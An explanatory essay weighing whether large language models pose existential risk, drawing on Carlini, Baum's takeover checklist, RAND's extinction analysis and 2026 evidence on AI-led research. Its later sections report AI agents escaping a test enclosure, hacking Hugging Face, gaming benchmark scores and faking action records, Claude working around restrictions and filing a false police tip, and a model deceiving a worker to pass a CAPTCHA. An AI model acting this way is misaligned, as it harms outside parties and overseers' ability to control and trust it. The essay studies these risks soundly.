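# Do large language models pose an existential risk, and are they worth their dangers?

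## Stating the question: which model, which catastrophe, which decision

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. Researchers disagree about whether such systems could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and about whether their usefulness justifies the danger. Nicholas Carlini addressed both questions in a keynote at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2025. A month later he published a longer version, *Are large language models worth it?* (2025).

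Carlini is a security researcher who, according to his home page, mostly develops attacks on machine-learning systems. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps running notes on Carlini's work in *12 posts tagged “nicholas-carlini”*, reports that Carlini was once deeply sceptical that LLMs were useful at all, and that in March 2025 he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Carlini told his readers at the start that he would not work there if he thought the models did more harm than good, but that he also stands to gain financially from their success, and both facts should affect how people read him.

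He wrote that autumn that "Today's models do not pose an existential risk". If he knew that progress would stop within a year or so, he would advise researchers to set aside the far-off dangers. But if models could soon do any task that any person can do, those dangers would deserve much more of their attention, and a machine better than people at everything might well do existential harm. He did not know which would happen. Scores on one set of graduate-level science questions had risen from 55 per cent to 92 per cent in about a year, and although he thought the test a poor measure of graduate-level ability, he did not think anyone could dismiss such a fast rise. He disagreed with most of the arguments that doom is certain, but he asked people who rejected them to give a better reason than that they sound like science fiction.

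Carlini's final answer to the question in his title was "I don't know". He thought LLMs had a good chance of proving enormously valuable, which is why he works on them. He also pointed out that defenders of the models appeal to outcomes as extreme as the dangers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about doubling the human lifespan. Anyone who finds the risks fanciful should judge the promised benefits by the same standard.

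The date of the verdict matters because what models can do may change within months. In the 2025 text, Carlini expected that models would "soon" find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. *Monday AI Radar 19* quotes him in a 2026 talk saying that models now did so in very important software, without elaborate help, and that this had not been true three or four months earlier. A claim about what "LLMs" can or cannot do therefore needs to specify which models it covers.

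### How a text predictor came to act

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred independent experts helped to write, describes how developers make such a system. They start with a network of simple processing units, joined by connections of varying strength. The network makes predictions about billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then rewards answers that people prefer, or answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a sum. Developers do not write the resulting abilities in by hand, and they cannot fully predict how the system will behave.

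When the model is in use, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, based on the text so far. Software then picks one fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

Early chatbots were mostly too limited to endanger anybody. Developers then trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training answers "a sugar cube", while a model with it considers a pencil and a candle before answering "a coffee bean".

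The larger change came from ordinary software around the model, known as scaffolding. When the model's output contains a command, such as one to open a web page or run a program, the scaffolding executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Repeated enough times, this loop turns the text predictor into an agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. In February 2026 Carlini had a team of Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who has built several compilers, thinks a strong undergraduate team might have produced something similar. What an LLM can do therefore depends partly on the model and partly on what people connect it to.

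### The words for the danger

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. Catastrophic risk is the wider class of dangers that could kill very large numbers of people without ending humanity. People easily confuse the two. *Monday AI Radar 19* distinguishes them, calling cyberattacks the biggest short-term AI risk and saying they could disrupt several critical systems, but are not an extinction-level danger.

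A takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control of the world and people can no longer stop them. A permanent takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

Misuse and loss of control are ways that harm of any size can come about. In misuse, a person does the harm and the model is the tool. Carlini's example is an untrained person with access to a laboratory who makes a pandemic virus by following a model's instructions. For now he regards LLMs as tools, though he does not rule out someday classing them with enriched uranium. In loss of control, the model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. This can be minor. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use, none of them catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the phrase only for cases where regaining control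 would be extremely costly or impossible. It judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for that, and noted that experts disagree about whether extinction by this route is plausible.

None of this requires a model to want anything. Carlini compares such a model to Stockfish, a chess program that has no desires but still plays moves that help it win from whatever position it is in.

Expected loss is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a chemical plant has one chance in a hundred of an accident that would kill 500 people. The expected loss is 0.01 × 500 = 5 deaths. Suppose some other activity has one chance in a million of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 deaths. The second event is ten thousand times less likely than the first, but its expected loss is 1,600 times as large.

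This reasoning underlies the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's point, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention when the possible harm is so great. However, the product is only as good as the numbers that go into it, and the one in a million above is invented. The product also conceals that eight thousand deaths can't occur in the example, where either nobody dies or everybody does.

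### Four questions that people run together

"Are LLMs worth it?" contains at least four questions.

1. Could a current model, one in use in late 2026, cause an existential catastrophe?
2. Could one of its successors?
3. Is using current models worth it?
4. Is building stronger ones worth it?

What a model could do is a factual question. People can test existing models to answer it, but can only forecast the answer for models that don't exist yet. Deciding whether to use or build a model depends on that answer, and also on a view of the benefits and how much danger is acceptable for their sake.

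A family doctor might think that today's language models pose no existential risk and are worth using, but that future models will pose one and are not worth building. A model drafts her referral letters, and she reads each one before it goes out. This saves her an hour a day, and nothing she has seen or read suggests that the model could kill everyone. She also believes that companies may, within ten years, build systems that plan better than people in every field, and that nobody knows how to keep such a system in check. So she keeps using the model for her letters and would vote to stop the next generation. She may have her facts wrong, but she has not contradicted herself, because she judges the danger of the model she uses to be tiny and her vote concerns a different one.

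People do hold positions close to hers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about AI far beyond human ability, and they mean its title literally. In the *Introduction* on the book's website, they answer the question of whether ChatGPT could kill us all: "No. The worry is about forthcoming advances in AI."

But their longer answer, in If Anyone Builds It's *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, is that the big companies are trying to make superintelligence, and that chatbots are what they have produced so far. If that is right, the doctor's subscription helps fund the machine she would vote against. Her four answers are still consistent, but she should count that contribution against using the model.

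Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", would give a different answer about building. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, as those of electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of society's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track". He advises governments to build resilience and help the technology spread.

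Yet even they share some views with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI wipes out nearly everybody in 2030. Carlini brought the two groups together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, and wrote the first draft. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, by which they mean systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They agree that if such systems arrived within a decade, nothing about the result would be normal, and that nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems. Their disagreement is about future systems, specifically how soon strong AGI will arrive and whether progress in the laboratory can produce it without a long period of trial in the world.

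### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics object to discussing existential risk at all. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and labour, argue that wrongful arrests, surveillance, wage theft and deepfake pornography are happening now, while extinction is a fantasy. They say company leaders sign statements about extinction because doing so makes their products seem powerful and directs regulators towards imaginary scenarios. KQED, introducing an interview with the pair, sums up their view of AI's "boosters" and "doomers" as two sides of the same coin. The publisher's cover text for their book, *The AI Con*, says that AI will not take over the world.

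Part of their case rests on the claim, made in 2023, that LLMs cannot reason and amount to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives random answers to questions. That claim fits badly with models that find and exploit unknown flaws in important software. The rest of their argument, about who profits from frightening talk, would still hold even if the danger were real.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a milder complaint. In a 2023 tweet quoted by Techdirt, Narayanan called the long-term concerns valid but "strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". In their book *AI Snake Oil*, he and Kapoor warned against letting "the bugbear of existential risk" detract from more immediate harms. According to Carlini, Kapoor has since said publicly that he regrets the word "detract".

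Carlini thinks that people who worry about the harms LLMs already do, such as higher electricity bills and encouragement of suicide, and people who worry about extinction are like two groups of protesters at a coal-fired power station. One group lives nearby and breathes the soot. The other has come from far away because it fears what burning coal will do to the climate over decades. The groups have different reasons for protesting, but they want much the same thing, and neither danger makes the other less real.

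He adds three arguments. First, he wants to recruit researchers who currently make models more capable, so the two camps need not compete for the same people. By his count, about 80 per cent of the papers at the conference were about better models, and between 10 and 20 per cent had anything to do with safety. Second, someone good at one problem may be useless on the other. Third, he believes progress against either kind of harm currently tends to help with the other, though he concedes that this could change. Someone who expects extinction might think it reasonable to make every computer chip report its calculations to a government, while someone who cares mainly about privacy might find that intolerable.

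The coal comparison is a good argument against the idea that one must choose, but a weaker one against Bender and Hanna. Both groups of protesters can point at the same smoke, whereas the extinction danger comes mostly from models that do not exist yet, and Bender and Hanna dispute whether that danger exists at all.

Experiments can partly test whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, while a control group read none. The existential-threat headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently lower concern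 about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than existential ones. In one experiment, readers of the existential-threat headlines rated the impact of immediate harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger experiment that followed did not reproduce this effect.

This is decent evidence against distraction among the public. But Bender and Hanna were complaining about regulators, and five headlines are little evidence of how a ministry spends its time or money, which may really be limited. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that existential risk must be faced eventually, but that policymakers with few resources should put most of them into urgent harms. That advice relied on the belief that general intelligence was remote and that AI agents were nowhere near doing research at the level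 of an ordinary technician. If there is less time than Brookings assumed, the case for waiting is weaker. How much attention extinction deserves therefore depends on how likely it is, which an argument about distraction cannot settle.

### The order of an assessment

An assessment can take the questions in an order that lets each step supply what a later one needs.

1. List what a model would have to be able to do, and what access it would need, to bring about an existential catastrophe.
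2. Check current models against the list, with tests recent enough to describe them.
3. Estimate a probability, separately for current models and for their successors.
4. Count what the models are good for, and the everyday harms they already do.
5. Put the benefits and the expected loss on one scale. The usual method is cost-benefit analysis, a comparison of all the gains and losses from a decision, mostly in money.
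6. Compare the answer with how people treat cars, kitchen appliances and aircraft, which also kill, and find out where the likeness fails.
7. Decide whether to set a risk threshold, a level of risk above which nobody may build or release a model, whatever its benefits. Carlini advises writing such limits down beforehand as if-then statements, so that a person who thinks a capability impossible has already settled what to do if it appears.

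## Listing what a catastrophe would require of a model

One way to check whether a model could cause a disaster is to list what the disaster would require and compare that with what the model can do. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, did this for takeover in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024). He took the requirements from older theoretical writing about AI and the capabilities from published work on models such as GPT-4. He wanted to know whether a model could take over, so he avoided asking whether it counts as "generally intelligent" or "superintelligent".

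The older writing describes two sorts of takeover. In a rapid one, a single system quickly gains enormous abilities, perhaps by improving its own code, and defeats its human opponents and any rival systems. Baum applies this to LLMs, which developers train to pick the next fragment of text well. A very advanced model might seize the world's resources to do more of the calculation this requires, and everyone would die as a side effect.

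In a gradual takeover, firms hand LLMs more and more of the work of running industry, armies and infrastructure, which is very profitable at first. Eventually people can't remove the models without bringing those systems down. Human supervision then lapses, the models behave more and more erratically, and people end up without the resources they need to live. Baum offers both stories as illustrations, not predictions.

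### Seven characteristics and a formula

Baum adapted six capabilities from a list by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and added a condition about goals. For each, he looked at what the models of 2023 and early 2024 could do.

1. Intelligence amplification: the system can increase its own abilities, by getting more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code. Researchers had used language models to write a million programming problems with solutions, and then used these to improve the models' programming. Such gains stayed within one field.
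2. Strategizing: the system can plan towards a distant goal while intelligent opponents try to stop it. GPT-4 struggled even to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order. It produced "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we".
3. Social manipulation: the system can get people to help it, knowingly or not, through persuasion, trade, deception or threats. In one much-cited incident, a model told a human worker that it had a vision impairment, so that the worker would solve a website's anti-robot puzzle for it.
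4. Hacking: the system can find and exploit security flaws in pursuit of its own goals. Models already helped people attack and defend computers, but people directed the work.
5. Technology research: the system can invent things, such as weapons or surveillance tools, that give it power over people. Meta withdrew Galactica, its model for scientists, after three days because it made up false science.
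6. Economic productivity: the system can earn money to buy computing power or influence, or do so much of the economy's work that nobody needs people any more. Models made some workers more productive, while the companies selling them lost money.
7. Dangerous goals: the system pursues something that would lead it to take over and then to use its control catastrophically, whether or not it aims at harm.

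The evidence on goals pointed both ways. Taken literally, picking the best next fragment of text is already a dangerous goal, because more computers would help and the task doesn't require living people. But a model that only recognises statistical patterns may have no notion of a world outside its text. Baum noted that this is reassuring only about models that probably couldn't take over anyway, since any model that could would have a notion of the outside world, and its goals might therefore be dangerous after all.

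He put the pieces together in a formula:

R = P_T(C1 … C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of takeover catastrophe from a particular system. P_T is the probability that the system can take over, which depends on the six capabilities, C1 to C6. P_K is the probability that catastrophe follows if it can, which depends on its goals, C7.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model has a 0.2 per cent chance of being able to take over (P_T), and that a model with that ability would cause a catastrophe one time in four. Then R = 0.002 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If its successor plans much better and P_T rises to 10 per cent, R = 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or one in 40, even though the two models have the same goals.

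Baum gave no numbers for real models and no rule for calculating P_T from the six capabilities. He points out that the capabilities are related. A system that manipulates people well can trick them into giving it access to computers, and a system that earns money can pay for research. Multiplying the six probabilities together treats the capabilities as independent, so the result can be badly wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each capability has an even chance of reaching the necessary level. Multiplying gives a one in 64 chance of having all six, but if they tend to arrive together, the chance could be close to one in two.

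Baum concluded that the models of the time showed some ability under all six headings but fell well short of what a takeover may need. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's plain-language summary, *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, lists intelligence amplification, strategizing, hacking and technology research as the worst shortfalls. Poor strategizing mattered most to Baum because he found it difficult to imagine a takeover by a system that could not plan. He described the probability that those models could take over as low, "perhaps very low".

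He gave three reasons for not calling the risk zero. The models might have had abilities that nobody had found, though he thought this unlikely because so many people were looking. It was also uncertain what a takeover would require. And a model might have been hiding its abilities to seem safe, which is hard to rule out for any AI system.

Baum thought the verdict could change depending on what developers built. He wanted governments and companies to watch for models gaining the capabilities on his list. On the first of these, he said he would worry much more if existing LLMs were doing most of the leading research on new ones. At least his evidence on hacking is already dated.

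### Why killing everyone is harder than killing many

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines what it would take for an AI to kill every human being. The researchers set aside whether an AI would try and asked only whether it could succeed. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

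The researchers did not think nuclear weapons could kill everyone. Even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions could not reach everybody. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. The war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive and might rebuild. The researchers also doubted that an AI could start such a war. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that they thought strict safeguards prevented it "at present", but that this could change if governments put AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access.

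The researchers worried more about engineered disease. Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To reduce eight billion people to 8,000, a disease would have to kill 99.9999 per cent of them, including people on remote islands and everyone who had isolated themselves when the news broke. The team thought that somebody probably could design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, but that it would be difficult to reach the isolated survivors. By then, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the power stations and data centres that an AI runs on would almost certainly have shut down for lack of people to run them. The researchers could not rule out extinction by this route or say whether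 it was likely.

The third route came closest to disproving RAND's hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat but was unsure what AI would contribute to it.

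Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things for any of these plans to work:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

An AI would have to meet every one of these requirements to cause a catastrophe. The researchers also considered combinations of threats. A pathogen would not have to kill quite as many people if nuclear strikes on the surviving towns followed, and a small, weakened population might not survive the next natural disaster.

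RAND's fourth item is the most useful addition to Baum's list because it explains why killing the last few thousand people is so much harder than killing the first few billion. An attacker that depends on electricity has to kill the remaining survivors after destroying the society that supplied its power.

The two analyses disagree about whether a catastrophe requires intent. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, whereas nobody has to intend any harm in Baum's gradual takeover. RAND's conclusion is convincing for the routes it studied, which require a long secret campaign. It doesn't apply to people slowly losing the means to live, because each step in that process looks like good business and needs no secrecy.

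Campaigners at the Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everybody. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. Once an AI had control, they argue, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. They also see no reason why a system far cleverer than the people analysing it would keep to the three routes that RAND examined.

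The first point is a good one, and it matters because a permanent loss of control is already an existential catastrophe. Causing extinction can be very hard while taking over is much easier. Rotterdam shows that a credible threat may require little killing. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, so the example doesn't explain how an AI would come to pose such a threat.

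The point about unforeseen routes is difficult to test. One reader of the reply asked for a concrete example of a strategy that RAND had missed. ABC News reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over these dangers, has admitted it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, dismisses the scenarios as science fiction. I don't expect a list of known routes to cover everything a superintelligence could do. That is a reason to be more uncertain about future systems, but it is little evidence about any particular model.

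### The argument that LLMs are harmless by nature

Listing the requirements for a catastrophe is unnecessary if some fact about LLMs guarantees that they will never meet them. The best-known attempt to establish such a fact is a 2024 study by Sheng Lu and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Bath, published at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

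They were testing "emergent abilities", which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. If arithmetic can appear this abruptly as models grow, planning or deception might too, and nobody could predict it by testing smaller models.

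Lu and colleagues suspected that high scores might reflect the examples in the prompt as much as any new ability. Experimenters often put a few solved examples there, and models are good at continuing the pattern, which researchers call in-context learning. The team ran models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, and separated the effect of the examples from the effects of step-by-step prompting and of instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions. Without examples, the models did only marginally better than random guessing on all but two tasks. Those two were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words, which relies on fluency. The researchers concluded that in-context learning, memory and fluency together explained what the models could do, so there was no need to suppose that they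 reasoned.

Harish Tayyar Madabushi, one of the study's leaders, argues in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* that a system which works by following examples needs clear instructions for all but the most obvious tasks, and so lacks autonomy. The University of Bath's press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), went further and called LLMs "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". His co-leader Iryna Gurevych was more careful, saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". The German announcement, TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024), qualified its headline about complex thinking with "(yet)".

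The experiment is useful, but the conclusion about extinction doesn't follow from it. A model that shows a skill only when given examples still has that skill, and people with bad intentions can supply examples too. The need for instructions doesn't keep a person in charge either, because in an agent the model can write a plan and the scaffolding can feed it back as the next instruction. Knowing that in-context learning produced an ability also doesn't let anyone predict which tasks the next model will manage through in-context learning.

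The study also covered models from before developers began rewarding long chains of reasoning. Berti and colleagues question its relevance in light of later models, mentioning that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7 per cent on a set of doctoral-level science questions. A high score alone can't show that a model reasons, because the study was about what produces such scores. But it does undermine the forecast in the University of Bath announcement that larger models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills", at least if those skills are judged by what a model can do.

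Researchers also dispute whether abilities really arrive suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues review, argued that many jumps come from marking answers simply right or wrong, and that performance improves smoothly when answers can earn partial credit. Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can be a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one fragment of text wrong but is off by 7,000. They also describe 2026 experiments in which Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting points. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others failed, while the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. If larger models behave the same way, a safety test on one training run may be a poor guide to the next.

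In Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), the economics writer Noah Smith made a different argument, based on the nature of LLMs. He said that people assume a fluent talker has the rest of human intelligence too, just as they assume a hand at the end of a sleeve is attached to an arm. He argued that LLMs were not artificial general intelligence, ran only when a person typed something, and could only talk. He went through nuclear war, bioweapons, killer robots and other ways humanity might die, and found no plausible path from a chatbot to any of them. A terrorist could ask a chatbot for a recipe, he said, but the recipe would already be in a book or on the web.

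Three years later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), Smith withdrew part of this. He says he would still have been right if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs", but he had missed that computer code is a language too, so a system that produces text can also write programs and act through them. He now worries most about a terrorist who gets an AI to design a hundred viruses and hack automated laboratories into making them. He still thinks an army of robots is some way off, because AI needs people to act for it in the physical world.

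A system can be bad at many things people do and still have everything on Baum's list, so general intelligence is the wrong test. The objection that "all they do is talk" described the software around the models of early 2023 more than the models themselves. Smith's better argument was that if a persuasive chatbot could talk somebody into launching weapons, so could a cult leader, and the weapons need better safeguards either way. That still seems right, but it doesn't prove that LLMs add nothing to the danger.

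A broader version of the argument is that deep learning, the method behind LLMs, has limits that no amount of data or computing power will overcome. Baum leaned towards this view, which is partly why he expected the risk from future LLMs to stay low. But he noted that experts were split and thought the opposing view deserved some weight. Dario Amodei holds that opposing view, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he expects the AI that could endanger civilisation to be "likely similar to today's LLMs in form", though it might consist of several models working together.

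### Where requirement lists go wrong

Baum warned that his seven characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a catastrophe. The absence of one is reassuring only if a catastrophe can't happen without it, and a model with all seven may still lack something necessary that isn't on the list.

The lists are incomplete. Smith left starvation out of his 2023 list and added it in 2026, after realising that AI may soon write the software in nearly every tractor and harvester. Baum's list has no separate entry for keeping the power on, which RAND thought essential. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a rogue AI that evades oversight, copies itself and resists attempts to shut it down, but Baum names only copying among his capabilities. Baum deliberately left out detail because a full account of what a machine needs to conquer the world might help somebody build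 one.

Other items may be unnecessary. A system does not need to hack into a power grid if the grid's owner has given it the password. One account of gradual takeover that Baum discusses requires only planning, skill with people and economic usefulness, so a model that never improved its own code could still take part. RAND's requirement that an AI survive without human maintainers applies to extinction, but not to a permanent loss of control in which people stay alive and keep the machines running.

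A group of agents can also meet all the requirements together when no single agent does. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues call one version of this "patchwork AGI", in which many limited agents combine different skills to do what none could do alone. To produce a financial analysis report, for example, one agent might find the figures, another analyse them and a third write the text. Standard ways for agents to exchange messages make such teams easier to assemble. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) concludes that checking each agent separately does not establish that the whole system is safe.

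The partner may be another kind of program. Baum's example is a system that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, in which a planning algorithm makes up for the language model's weakness at strategy. The partner may also be a person. In Smith's virus scenario, the terrorist supplies the goal, the model supplies the skill, and automated laboratories do the physical work. In that case, Baum's P_K depends on who can get hold of the model, and a test showing that the model has no dangerous goals of its own would not rule out the danger. The physical work could also become easier. In a paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots in ordinary use will be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

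## Checking current models against that list

Most of the evidence behind Baum's verdict is now out of date. The models he scored, from 2023 and early 2024, planned badly, hacked only when a person directed them, and contributed little to AI research. The models of late 2026 do far better on all three. But for each of his seven characteristics, they still lack something that a takeover would probably need.

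### How much AI research AI now does

One of Baum's warning signs was LLMs doing most of the leading research on new LLMs. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measurement that comes close to testing this, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and models had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in them. The rating scale, from the research group Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to AI doing the work entirely alone. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", which means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

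By this measure, Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully alone.

Baum's warning sign has not quite appeared, since 26 per cent is not most, but the rise took only six months. An obvious weakness of the figure is that Claude rated Claude. A count of tasks also doesn't show which ones matter. If a model runs every experiment but a person decides which are worth running, that person may still determine how fast the research goes.

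Jaffe and Sherburn tested that kind of decision in *TasteVal* (October 2026) by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts at each task from a group of 24 human experts. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

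Eight tasks do not make up a research programme, and someone else had already chosen the problems. Still, this is much stronger evidence than Baum had. The model did better than experts at something many people would have called research judgement. Nobody has yet reported a model that designs, trains and checks its successor without people, and finds the chips to do it.

### Hacking without a person in charge

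Two things have changed since Baum found models useful to hackers but apparently unable to hack on their own account.

Models have become very good at finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. At first it gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software. Criminals have also benefited from AI, though less dramatically. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not novel, and it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

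Models have also hacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the agents found an unknown flaw in the barrier around the test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to test the limits of what they could do.

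METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents had improvised a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They divided up the work, shared discoveries and looked for ways to cheat the benchmark's scoring. Some ran experiments that risked lowering their own scores because the results might help the others, and some faked parts of the record of their actions.

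Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had earlier turned a little-used German programmers' wiki into another message board. Their internet access was supposed to be read-only, but the old site accepted edits through the kind of request they could make. They left about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. Researchers also linked OpenAI agents to hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a public software repository, in May.

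*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He said that the security around them was extremely lax and that they communicated because doing so earned them rewards. Guerrero-Saade, the security researcher who dismissed the extinction scenarios, called the attack negligence.

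They are probably right about the cause. If sharing answers raises scores, training can teach agents to share them without anyone intending it. But this is a weak reason for reassurance, because Baum's list covers what a system could do, and removing the safeguards is a sensible way to find out. The break-in is good evidence that agents can escape a poor enclosure and attack an outside company, but much weaker evidence about whether they could escape a good one.

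It is weaker evidence about strategizing against determined opponents. Dividing a job among hundreds of agents takes far more ability than GPT-4 showed when it struggled with reversed sentences. But these agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read, and they spent much of their effort trying to raise a test score.

### Unintended actions and the question of goals

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

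Fortune reported a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, which the police called unacceptable.

The account is useful partly because the failure it describes is so ordinary. It can happen whenever a model treats a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task, even if the model isn't brilliant or part of a swarm. In September, ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) noted that all the incidents known by then involved safeguards that companies had removed on purpose. Anthropic's October account also covered internal use, so deliberately risky testing no longer seems to explain every incident.

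The account shows no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own from one task to the next. Claude also did not prevent Anthropic from cutting off its access. These were losses of control in the everyday sense, far short of the irreversible kind.

The two-month delay may be the more worrying part. According to Anthropic figures reported by IT之家, an automatic monitor checks the actions of the company's agents before they happen, and in August it blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion decisions, or at least 20,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read roughly the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000. Most flagged behaviour may well be harmless, but people will see the dangerous cases only if the software ranks them near the top.

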